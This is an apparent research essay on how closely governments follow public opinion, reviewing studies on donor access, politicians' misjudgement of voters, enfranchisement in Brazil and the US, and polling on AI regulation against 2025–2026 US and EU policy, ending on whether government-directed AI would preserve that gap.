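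Chinese city governments were at least as helpful as elected officials in these studies. Distelhorst and Hou (2017), in *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, sent 1,225 requests for information to mayors' offices and received a useful answer to 43%. Elected representatives had lower rates in several similar studies of democracies. Marginal Revolution's *Street-Level Responsiveness of City Governments in China, Germany, and the United States* (2021) quotes an experiment that compared more than 6,000 cities directly. Chinese and German cities answered 36–37% of questions about starting a business, and American cities answered 22%.

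Chinese mayors depend on their superiors for promotion, not on voters, yet their offices answer letters from citizens. Distelhorst and Hou found that the offices served citizens better in cities whose economies had more industry and services, and in cities with more social unrest. They argue that the government learns from the letters where public services are failing and where people are angry, and that people would stop writing if nobody replied.

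Jiawei Fu, Zeren Li and Haibing Yan (2025) matched complaints about municipal services in central Shanghai with housing prices in each apartment complex. Officials dealt with complaints faster in richer complexes, but people in poorer ones were about as likely to get a good outcome, according to PoliSciData's *Wealth Speeds Bureaucratic Response in Shanghai, Yet Poor Areas Get Similar Outcomes*. The researchers attribute the difference in speed to pressure for efficiency, and the similar outcomes to officials' fear of unrest. The comparison covers only problems that people reported and that a city office could fix.

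Requests fare best when a person can make them alone and an official can grant them without giving up authority, as with a question about a benefit. The government is much less tolerant of people who organize, even when it gives them what they want. In June 2017, hundreds of people in Shanghai marched against housing rules that some of them blamed for reducing the value of their homes. ChinaFile's *Do Street Protests Work in China?* reports that police dragged off and detained protesters and that the authorities ordered Chinese media not to cover the march. By the next day, the city appeared to have softened the rules.

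Protest has sometimes changed national policy as well. After unrest over land and demolitions, the central government required market-rate compensation for city homeowners whose houses were demolished, and several provinces set up social security for farmers who had lost their land. Community and substitute teachers protested about their benefits but won no comparable policy.

Pressure from above can also produce replies that do little for the person who wrote in. Researchers who studied China's online petition system between 2022 and 2024 found that local officials, facing heavy workloads and strict penalties, often answered mechanically to satisfy their superiors. Distelhorst and Hou excluded uninformative replies from their 43%, but Chen and colleagues counted any reply that wasn't automated, including one that only asked for more details.

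## What moves governments away from the public, and what moves them closer?

Giving more people votes that count has the best record of bringing governments closer to the public. In Brazil and the United States, governments soon spent more on what the newly included voters needed. The evidence on what keeps governments away from the public is patchier. An experiment shows that donors get meetings with more senior people, and surveys show that politicians often misjudge public opinion, but nobody knows how much either one affects policy.

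To explain a gap between public opinion and policy, rather than just measure it, researchers need a change that affected some officials or places but not others, for reasons unrelated to their politics. Sometimes they can create that change in an experiment. Otherwise they look for a natural experiment, such as a rule that happened to take effect in some towns before others.

### Donors and access

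Campaign money is often blamed for moving governments away from the public, but its effect is very hard to measure with ordinary data. If an environmental group gives only to legislators who already agree with it, donations will correlate with friendly votes even if the money changes nothing. If a company passes over its reliable supporters and gives to wavering legislators, the money may be effective and still show no correlation with votes. A 2003 literature survey found that more than three quarters of the research on campaign finance was inconclusive or pointed the other way.

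Kalla and Broockman (2016) got around this with an experiment, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, wanted US House representatives to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. In each of 191 districts, it recruited about a dozen of its members who had donated to political campaigns, then emailed the local representative's office to ask for a half-hour meeting. All 191 representatives belonged to the same party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill.

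Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three with similar representatives. In each group, they randomly picked one office to get an email calling the visitors "local campaign donors". The other two got the same email with the words "local constituents" instead. All the visitors were donors, so the offices differed only in whether they were told this.

| Who agreed to a meeting | Visitors described as constituents | Visitors described as donors |
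|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were more than three times as likely to get a meeting with somebody senior (12 of 64 offices, against 7 of 127 for non-donors), though they were not clearly more likely to get a meeting at all. Because these numbers are small, the true effect on senior meetings could be a good deal smaller or larger, but it is unlikely to be zero.

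The email didn't say that the visitors had donated to that representative. Offices may have hoped for future donations, or thought that a group that mentions its donors must care a lot about its bill. Someone who hands a legislator a large cheque in person presumably gets at least as much attention as someone identified as a donor by two words in an email.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about policy. Congress never voted on the bill, and only nine of the representatives cosponsored it during the study, at equal rates in the two groups. A meeting with a chief of staff gives a donor a chance to persuade, but how often donors succeed is unknown.

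Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials*, found no donor advantage when they sent public-records requests to city governments in five American states. The two results may be compatible. A city has a legal duty to answer a records request, whoever sends it, whereas a chief of staff has limited time and can choose how to spend it. Donors may therefore gain most where officials have the most discretion. But the experiments also differ in the level of government and the kind of request, so this explanation is a guess.

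### Deciding what Congress talks about

Money may have more influence on which problems reach a vote than on how legislators vote. Jana Morgan, a political scientist, told the Russell Sage Foundation that researchers had looked for the influence of money in bills and roll calls while "taking the agenda as a given". *Hijacking the Agenda*, her book with Witko and two other colleagues, studies the agenda itself, using nearly half a billion words spoken on the floors of Congress between 1995 and 2016, according to the prize citation in Political Science Now (2022). Members who received more money from business groups talked more about the deficit and other priorities of the well-off, while those who received more from unions talked more about wages and inequality.

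Peter Enns, whose work seriously weakened Gilens's evidence on affluent influence, co-wrote the book. The two positions are consistent, because a dataset of polled proposals can't detect influence over what never comes up. Suppose the public's main complaint is about wages, but the legislature spends a year debating the deficit instead. It could follow the majority on every deficit question it votes on and still do nothing about wages.

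It is less clear that the money causes the talk. A working paper from the same team, Enns, Kelly and colleagues' *The Power of Economic Interests and the Congressional Economic Policy Agenda* (2016), argues that members of Congress have to signal support for organized interests, by talking about the problems those interests care about, before the interests will fund them. The prospect of money may still have changed what members said, but a member who sincerely worries about the deficit would give the same speeches and attract the same donors. No experiment has separated these two explanations.

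### The jobs legislators used to have

Legislators might also drift from the public because few of them have lived as most of the public does. Blue-collar workers made up less than 2% of Congress a century ago, and the share was no higher when Nicholas Carnes published *White-Collar Government* in 2013, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. Carnes compared House members' previous occupations with their votes on economic policy. He found that members from white-collar jobs, especially privileged ones in the private sector, tended to hold more conservative economic views and to vote accordingly. In his summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, he attributes this to the beliefs about the economy that they brought to office, and stresses that they seldom showed open favouritism toward their own class.

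Stonecash, in *Districts and Voter Mobilization Matter More*, disputes how much of this is due to the legislators themselves. A former machinist probably has the best chance of winning in a district full of machinists, and a lawyer elected there might vote much the same way. Researchers can compare legislators from similar districts, but they can't assign a machinist to one district and a lawyer to another. Fewer than one member in fifty comes from a working-class job, so predicting how a Congress with a large working-class bloc would behave means going far beyond the data.

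Better evidence that the person in office matters comes from India, though it concerns sex rather than class. India reserves a third of village council leaderships for women and chooses the villages more or less at random. In 2004 Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo reported that councils whose leadership was reserved for a woman invested more in what village women had asked for, especially drinking water. So changing who holds office can change what a government does. But a village head has a budget and a lot of freedom, while a member of a national parliament usually votes with the party. Adding working-class members to a disciplined party may change little unless they also gain a say in what the party decides.

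### What politicians think voters want

A legislator who wants to follow the public has to know what it thinks. In 2014, Broockman and Skovron asked roughly 1,800 state legislators and candidates to estimate what percentage of people in their district agreed with various statements (*Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, 2017). They compared the answers with a survey of 56,200 Americans that used nearly identical statements.

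| Statement | Actual average support | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Require background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Always allow abortion as a matter of choice | 55% | 46% |
| Grant legal status to working illegal immigrants with clean records | 46% | 37% |
| Allow same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Let employers refuse to cover birth control on religious grounds | 44% | 47% |
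| Let police question anyone they think is in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |

Politicians thought their districts were more conservative than they were on all seven issues. They did know which districts were more liberal than others, so their beliefs were responsive to public opinion but not congruent with it. Because these errors lean in the same direction, they don't cancel out across a legislature as random errors would.

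Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians judge their districts by the people they hear from. In a 2008 survey, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office to express an opinion, and they contacted Republican members especially often. Republican politicians account for much of the error, but Democratic politicians also overestimated how many of their constituents were conservative, which wishful thinking can't explain.

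The most striking number in the table, on background checks, is somewhat suspect. In 2016 voters in Maine rejected a ballot measure requiring background checks on most private gun sales, with about 48% in favour, and a similar measure in Nevada passed by less than one percentage point. A politician who guessed 48% would have been far from the poll result but almost exactly right about the Maine vote. The campaigns against these measures may have misled people, or voters may have become more cautious when they had to approve an actual law. In either case, some of politicians' apparent ignorance may be a sense of how much support a measure would keep in a contested vote, though this is very unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

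The problem extends beyond the United States. For *Inaccurate Politicians*, Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues interviewed 866 national and regional politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland in 2018 and 2019. Those outside Switzerland estimated national opinion on eight proposals. Ordinary citizens did the same.

| | Politicians | Citizens | Random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majorities placed on the wrong side, out of eight | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
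| Average error, in percentage points | 17.6 | 20.9 | About 29–32 |

Politicians are about three points better at estimating public opinion than members of the public with nothing at stake. They were wrong about which side had the majority 29% of the time, and 70% of those mistakes were on proposals where at least 60% of people with an opinion took the same side. About a fifth of the politicians did no better than a coin toss at identifying the majority. Politicians were no better at estimating support among their own party's voters than among the general public, so a focus on their own supporters doesn't explain the errors.

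Politicians in these countries also tended to overestimate how conservative the public was. In the same set of interviews, 81% of them did so, with the largest errors on pensions. The main exception was immigration, where Canadian and German politicians thought the public was more liberal than it was. Politicians of the left and the right mostly made the same mistake. Broockman and Skovron's explanation doesn't fit these countries well, because conservatives there were generally no more likely than liberals to contact politicians, except about pensions. Business lobbying could be part of the explanation, and so could the habit of assuming that other people agree with you. Alexander Furnas has found that habit among unelected officials, lobbyists and media figures, according to the Niskanen Center.

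Politicians judge public opinion more accurately when they try to. Butler and Walgrave found that they were more accurate on issues they believed voters cared about, though not necessarily on issues voters actually cared about.

How much of the policy gap comes from these mistakes depends on what politicians would do if they knew better. Matsusaka found that legislators usually followed their ideology when it conflicted with opinion in their district. More accurate information about public opinion would not change the decisions of legislators who would ignore it.

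### Giving politicians the numbers

Political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether showing legislators their constituents' opinions changes how they vote. Before a special session of the New Mexico legislature in the summer of 2008, they surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals. They then sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with district opinion than the ones who received nothing.

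This is about as clean as evidence on responsiveness gets, because legislators were chosen at random to receive the numbers. But it covers only one session in one state, and legislators probably had few firm commitments on the question. A later estimate that the effect was nearly twice as large, after allowing for legislators passing the numbers on to each other, shouldn't be relied on. Alexander Coppock, who made the estimate, reported in *Information Spillovers* (2016) that his calculation had a coding error. Other experiments support the original finding. Broockman and Skovron cite work in which a few dozen phone calls from constituents changed how legislators voted.

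Kalla and Porter (2021), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, had far less success on a larger scale. In two experiments, they invited 2,346 legislators to look at an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Only 11% looked in one experiment and 2.3% in the other, according to the summary at PoliSciData. Those who did were no more accurate afterwards about what their constituents thought.

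Timing is the most likely reason for the difference. The New Mexico legislators received a few numbers about a decision they were about to make. Those in Kalla and Porter's study had to look up data on issues that might not come up for months, and busy offices ignore most of what arrives by email. The New Mexico result may also have been due to chance, or American politics may have become more partisan between the two studies, so that district opinion mattered less. Repeating the New Mexico experiment in several legislatures would cost little and resolve more than further debate about Gilens's data.

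Correct information can also fail to change minds. According to the Niskanen Center, Adam Thal found that politicians overestimated how many of their constituents were struggling financially, and that correcting them didn't change their opinions. This may be because a belief about how many people are poor doesn't settle what the government should do about it.

### Brazil's voting machines

Voting gives politicians a reason to care about public opinion. Until the 1990s, Brazilians voted by writing a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot, and about a quarter of the votes were blank or invalid, many of them from people who could barely read. The electronic machines that replaced the ballots had a keypad like a telephone's and showed a photograph of the candidate. The change was meant to speed up the count, but it also let millions more people cast valid votes.

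In the 1998 election, only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters received the machines. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, compared towns just above that line with towns just below it, which should have been alike except in their voting method. The machines sharply reduced wasted votes, mostly among less educated people. In a 2010 version of the paper, Fujiwara put the effect at 11% of the electorate. Nationally, valid votes rose from 75% to 90%, according to Democracy Technologies' *How e-voting can boost political responsiveness*.

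Health policy was largely up to the states, so the comparison between towns couldn't show whether policy had changed. For that Fujiwara used the fact that some states had many large municipalities and others had few. If S is the share of a state's voters who had machines in 1998, his two equations are:

Change in a state's health spending, 1994 to 1998 = a₁ + (θ₁ × S) + other influences

Change in a state's health spending, 1998 to 2002 = a₂ + (θ₂ × S) + other influences

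Every voter had a machine by 2002. If the machines caused the spending, states with a high S should raise spending first, which makes θ₁ positive, and states with a low S should catch up afterwards, which makes θ₂ negative. Health spending followed this pattern. Urban states might have been raising it for some other reason, but that reason would also have had to reverse four years later, just as the remaining voters got machines.

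After Brazil introduced electronic voting, health spending rose by about a third, according to Oxfam's *How introducing electronic votes in Brazil saved lives and increased health spending* (2017). Less educated mothers made more prenatal visits and had fewer underweight babies. There was no similar change among more educated mothers, most of whom could already vote. The voting machines also led to the election of more state legislators with little education, so part of the effect may have come from who held office.

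Brazil has only 27 states, counting the federal district, which is a small sample. *Free or fair elections?* points out that the machines also made it harder to falsify the count, a common form of fraud with paper ballots, and made it relatively more attractive to have people vote more than once. Politicians may have become more responsive partly because it was harder to invent votes, which would still be a good result but not an effect of helping people vote.

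### The Voting Rights Act and women's suffrage

A second case is the American South, where several states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from registering to vote until the Voting Rights Act of 1965 removed the tests. According to the NBER, an American economic research organization, fewer than 8% of Black people in Mississippi were registered just before the Act, but by 1967 more than half were registered in every southern state.

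*Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington, 2012) examines whether state money went to the places that gained new voters. It compares counties with many Black residents to counties with few, before and after the Act, in states that had used literacy tests and states that hadn't. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in the states with tests, aid grew by 40% in counties with many Black residents and 25% in the others, a difference of 15 points. In the states without tests, it grew by 28% and 24%, a difference of four points. Anything that helped Black communities across the South, such as a new federal programme, should affect both differences, so subtracting the second from the first leaves 11 points that probably came from ending the tests.

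Over 20 years, turnout and state aid both rose more where the Act had enfranchised more people. A county whose turnout rose by 10% received roughly 10% more from the state. The study shows that state politicians saw more reason to please these counties once more of their residents could vote. It tracks aid to counties, not to people, so it can't show how much of the aid local officials, many of them still white, spent on Black residents.

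The Act is now weaker. In April 2026 the Supreme Court made it nearly impossible to challenge district maps that dilute the power of underrepresented communities, according to *SCOTUS handed state lawmakers the power to decide whose vote counts* (2026) by The States Project, a group that campaigns on state elections. Cascio and Washington's estimate can't be used to predict the ruling's effect, because the ruling concerns how states draw districts and doesn't change people's right to vote. But if politicians reward the voters they need, we should expect a community to get less when mapmakers make its votes irrelevant.

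American women gained the vote state by state before the Nineteenth Amendment extended it nationally in 1920. Grant Miller used the different dates to estimate the effects of suffrage in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008). Local spending on public health jumped soon after women gained the vote and paid for large door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8–15%, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide. A slow drift toward progressive policies wouldn't produce such a sudden jump, even if the states that enfranchised women early were unusually progressive to begin with.

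Morgan-Collins (2018) notes that politicians later reversed some of the early gains. Congress created a federal programme for mothers and infants in 1921, but it ended in 1929. A common explanation is that politicians had feared women would vote as a bloc, and stopped worrying when they saw that women didn't. Politicians began responding to women once women could vote, but they seem to have kept responding only while they believed that ignoring women would lose them seats.

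### Letting citizens write the law

Voters in 24 American states can also bypass the legislature by drafting a law and putting it to a public vote through a ballot initiative (Robinson, 2021). This is useful when legislators have a personal stake in the issue. For example, most of the states that limit how long legislators can serve adopted the limits by initiative, since few legislators will vote to shorten their own careers. The possibility of an initiative could also have an effect, because a legislature that expects one may act first.

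Matsusaka's *Popular Control of Public Policy*, the study of ten issues in all 50 states, also compared states with and without initiatives. The majority's choice was 18–19 percentage points more likely to be policy where initiatives were available. It was also 11–13 points more likely where judges had to stand for re-election, presumably because such judges hesitate to strike down popular laws. (Not everyone will count that as an improvement.)

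An effect of 18 points is very large for this literature, and there is reason to doubt it. States did not get initiatives at random. Most that have them adopted them about a century ago, many of them in the West, and these states differ from the rest in other ways too. Data from fifty states also doesn't help much if a few of the ten issues produce most of the result. Other research, summarized in PoliSciData's *Direct Democracy Doesn't Change How Public Opinion and Policy Align in States*, compared the general liberalism of each state's policies with that of its residents and found that initiatives did not fundamentally change the match. Lax and Phillips, in their study of 39 policies, found that the largest influences were term limits, how prominent an issue was, and whether the legislature was professional, with good pay and staff.

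The work on general liberalism measures something closer to responsiveness, while Matsusaka measured congruence. Initiatives might correct a legislature on a few issues without changing how liberal the state's policies are overall. That would make them useful but much less powerful than 18 points suggests.

### Levers with evidence behind them

Making more people's votes count is the only one of these measures that researchers have shown to change government spending, and they found this in three quite different settings. Each case involved a large change, in which a government brought in people who had been almost entirely shut out. Most democracies now have fewer such people. Persuading more poor people to use a vote they already have may do less, and turnout did not predict the income gap across thirty European countries.

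Sending legislators local opinion data just before a vote worked in one good experiment and is cheap enough to try widely. Putting the data on a website has not worked. Neither approach will do much to sway a legislator who knows what the district wants and disagrees with it.

Researchers have tested one step in the argument for limiting campaign money, and found that donors do get meetings with more senior people in Congress. They haven't tested whether those meetings change laws, or whether limiting donations would stop wealthy people from getting them in some other way, though the argument may well be right on both points. The evidence for electing more working-class legislators and for holding more ballot initiatives is similarly incomplete. Both have a plausible mechanism, but the correlations that support them have other possible explanations.

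The levers that worked all gave politicians something to lose by ignoring people. Brazilian states had presumably known for years that poor mothers needed prenatal care, and what changed in 1998 was that the mothers could vote.

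## Does AI policy so far follow what the public wants?

US federal AI policy mostly doesn't follow what the public wants. About two thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, but the Trump administration has opposed new domestic rules and tried to stop states from enforcing theirs. Some state governments and many local voters have moved toward more regulation. The European Union's rules are closer to what people in most countries say they want, though the EU has started to loosen them. AI policy is only one policy area, but it is directly relevant to institution-directed AI because the same governments would set the AI's goals or limits.

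### What people in seven countries prefer

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and chose one from each pair. Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or technological innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The software combined these features at random, so if people chose safety proposals more often, it must have been because of the safety aim and not the other features.

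They chose safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or roughly 56% of the time against 44%. In about 43% of pairs, however, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. If p is the share who chose safety when the aims differed, then:

0.56 = (0.43 × 0.5) + (0.57 × p)

This makes p about 0.6. Safety beat innovation by about 60 to 40, a clear but not overwhelming preference. The overall preferences for government over company rules and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong.

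| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Preferred aim | Preferred rule-maker | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | No clear preference | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
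| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |

Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI needs regulation, but their lean toward safety was small enough to be due to chance, and India's was borderline. The two leading AI powers were the only countries whose people didn't favour international rules.

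Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that AI governance is "systematically misaligned with citizen demand", with the EU closest to what people want and the United States furthest away. Their survey supports this conclusion better for the United States than for China. They count China's national approach as a mismatch because people across the seven countries leaned toward international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones. China's government matches its own public on who should make the rules and at what level. This does not necessarily mean that the government responds to public opinion, because it controls much of what people hear about AI and may have shaped their views.

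The comparison is also rough because it reduces each government's approach to three labels, and the American labels describe federal policy, not California's. "People's safety against AI harms" may sound more concrete than "technological innovation in AI", although respondents first read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks. About four in ten respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the results were much the same among those who passed.

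In an exploratory analysis, people with high incomes, a lot of education and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else did, but favoured government rules over company rules more strongly. A government that followed only their views would give safety somewhat less weight than the public does, but it would also leave less to companies than the US government has. The influence of the affluent that Gilens described therefore doesn't fully explain American policy.

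### How wording changes the answers

Americans give quite different answers to questions that sound alike. The figures below come from four sources published within about three weeks of each other: Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), and an AP-NORC poll described in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

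| Pollster | Question, shortened | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | How important is it that the US establish guardrails for AI systems? | 91% very or somewhat important |
| Quinnipiac | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development"? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac | Which of four options is closest to what US AI companies should do? | 47% slow down, 30% stop building powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated |
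| Harvard CAPS/Harris | Should a bipartisan government agency regulate AI? | 74% of voters in favour |
| Navigator | Should there be more or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less |
| AP-NORC | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |

People who think existing rules are adequate can agree that guardrails are important but still oppose more regulation, which probably explains much of the drop from 91% to 66%. On pace, 77% chose slowing or stopping when Quinnipiac offered both, but only 64% told AP-NORC that development was too fast. AP-NORC offered an easy middle answer, which a quarter of respondents chose.

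Words like "independent" and "bipartisan" probably also raise support for an agency. Navigator found that people most trust experts outside government and the AI industry to regulate AI, and 39% told AP-NORC that neither party could do a good job on AI. So the 74% who want a bipartisan agency might not support the one a president set up.

Quinnipiac's question about safety standards is the most useful of these for judging policy because it pairs a specific requirement with a drawback, though the only drawback it mentions is delay. Opponents would certainly also bring up falling behind China, and AP-NORC found that Democrats and Republicans disagree about how much priority competition with other countries deserves. Support for background checks on gun sales was far lower in Maine's referendum than in polls, and the 86% support for safety standards might also fall during a hard campaign. Still,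 the standards could lose a third of their supporters and keep a majority.

### What governments did

In January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Congress has passed a law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, but it hasn't required AI companies to meet independent safety standards. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms.

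States did more. California passed a law in September 2025 that makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York followed with a similar law, the RAISE Act. Some Republicans in Congress had tried to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop it. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and nearly a year later the industry's largest political network was still campaigning for national rules that would override state laws.

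Trump restated his position to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", but Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust". The difference matters because most Americans tell pollsters they want robust regulation, while Lundgren and Tallberg's American respondents had no clear preference on international rules. But in both versions he also opposed "anything to control and stifle SI" (superintelligence, his term for AI), so his position conflicts with the polls whichever word he used.

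He also said that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, and his administration does regulate when China is involved. Days before the speech, it moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips in other countries' data centres.

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, with the strictest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing. Many of those duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards that companies would need weren't ready. A delay leaves the law's aims intact, but it is a step away from the safety-first approach that German respondents preferred. (Germany was the only EU country in the survey.)

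In Britain, Burnham has indicated that agreement on international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September. British respondents had one of the strongest preferences for safety and also favoured international rules. Burnham's plan matches their preference for acting internationally, but principles don't bind companies until they become law.

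### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, local voters decided some of these questions directly. Of 41 ballot measures about data centres in ten states, all but one went against the industry, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts thirteen states. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Some Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and others banned them entirely. Illinois had seven measures, several of them only advisory. A Wisconsin community voted to require public approval for any development costing more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

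Forty out of 41 exaggerates how one-sided national opinion is, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry. But polls point the same way. In an October survey, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, and several of the Ohio measures passed with more than 70% of the vote. Support in the polls seems to have carried over to the vote, unlike support for background checks in Maine.

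However, Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes these votes to anger over utility costs and pollution. Other voters worried about water and noise. These weren't votes on AI safety, and someone could vote for a ban without having a view on how to test an AI model. A company refused by one town can also build in the next, so the bans may affect where data centres go more than how quickly AI develops.

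Candidates for higher office noticed the anger too. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause in building data centres, and Sherrod Brown made the issue central to his successful Senate campaign in Ohio. Ruddock warns that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race, so nobody can say how many votes it changed. But ignoring the subject had begun to hurt politicians in elections.

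### What the industry spent

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Most attention went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026).

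The industry was split over regulation. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its biggest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, so one campaigner was wrong to tell Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". In a Democratic primary in New York, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

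The money won few contested races. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, but she lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Sledge thinks the industry had realized how unpopular it was. Spending on safe seats could still gain the industry allies in Congress, and Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that donors at least get meetings with senior people.

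Lobbying costs less than elections and continues no matter who wins them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), though that figure covers its lobbying on all issues.

These figures don't establish whether the money influenced policy. Campaign Legal Center, which advocates stricter campaign finance laws, argues that the industry clearly got favorable policy in return for its donations to Trump's inauguration. That may be true, but companies also give to politicians who already agree with them, and Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order before he was elected.

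### Why does federal policy differ from opinion?

One possible explanation is that most people don't vote based on AI. Navigator found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to prioritize it, but still rank it behind inflation and the economy. Data centres fit this explanation well, since people notice a higher electricity bill more than a missing safety standard. AI's low priority among voters can explain why Congress did little, but not why the president put effort into fighting state laws that most people would probably support.

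Policy might also just be slow. Support for more regulation rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026, and laws usually take longer than that. Under the thermostat model, demand for regulation should rise when the government supplies less than people want. But federal policy moved away from public opinion in 2025, so delay is at most part of the explanation.

Officials may know things that the public doesn't, but knowing more about AI doesn't seem to make people warier of regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI supported regulation more. Their test of knowledge was only three factual questions, one of them about deepfakes, so it is a poor measure of expertise. Experts might still have good objections to a particular rule that most people like.

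Fear of falling behind China fits the details of American policy better. A government with that fear would avoid slowing its own companies while restricting China's access to chips, which is what the administration has done. Trump has repeatedly warned that international rules could hold the United States back in the race. But companies opposed to regulation make the same argument, so we can't tell whether he was persuaded by the threat from China or by the companies.

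Industry influence is plausible for the same reason, and Enns's reanalysis of Gilens's data left the finding that interest groups have influence largely unchanged. The 99–1 Senate vote and the lost elections count against the idea that the industry reliably gets the policies it spends money to promote, but they don't rule out influence over less visible decisions, such as which bills get a hearing.

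The failure of a popular AI proposal may also need no special explanation, since Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki found that Congress passed only about 54% of the popular proposals they studied.

One policy area isn't enough to show which of these explanations is right, because several of them would account for the lack of a law. Even with 1,779 proposals, Gilens couldn't separate the influence of two income groups. Low salience will look less plausible if AI becomes a leading issue for voters and Congress still doesn't act. Fear of China will also look less plausible if the United States and China agree on limits that bind both and the White House still opposes rules at home.

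## Would an AI that obeys a government copy the gap, shrink it or enlarge it?

An AI that always obeyed a government would copy whatever gap exists between the government's orders and what the public wants. Whether that left people better or worse off than today would depend on whom the AI replaced. Officials, soldiers and contractors don't carry out every order as given, and what they do instead may be closer to what the public wants or further from it.

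Suppose a minister orders benefit offices to stop paying anyone who misses an appointment. One caseworker learns that a claimant was in hospital and records the appointment as kept. Another dislikes a claimant and marks him absent for arriving four minutes late. Scholars of public administration call the caseworkers' room for judgement "discretion".

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) describe how automation moves decisions from caseworkers to software. In a street-level bureaucracy, a caseworker meets the claimant and decides. In a screen-level one, she enters the facts into a program that guides her decision. In a system-level one, software decides and few or no caseworkers remain. Older software could safely take over only simple, repetitive decisions. They expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches skilled people across a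 wide range of mental work, to handle difficult cases too, and think governments would then give most tasks to AI by default.

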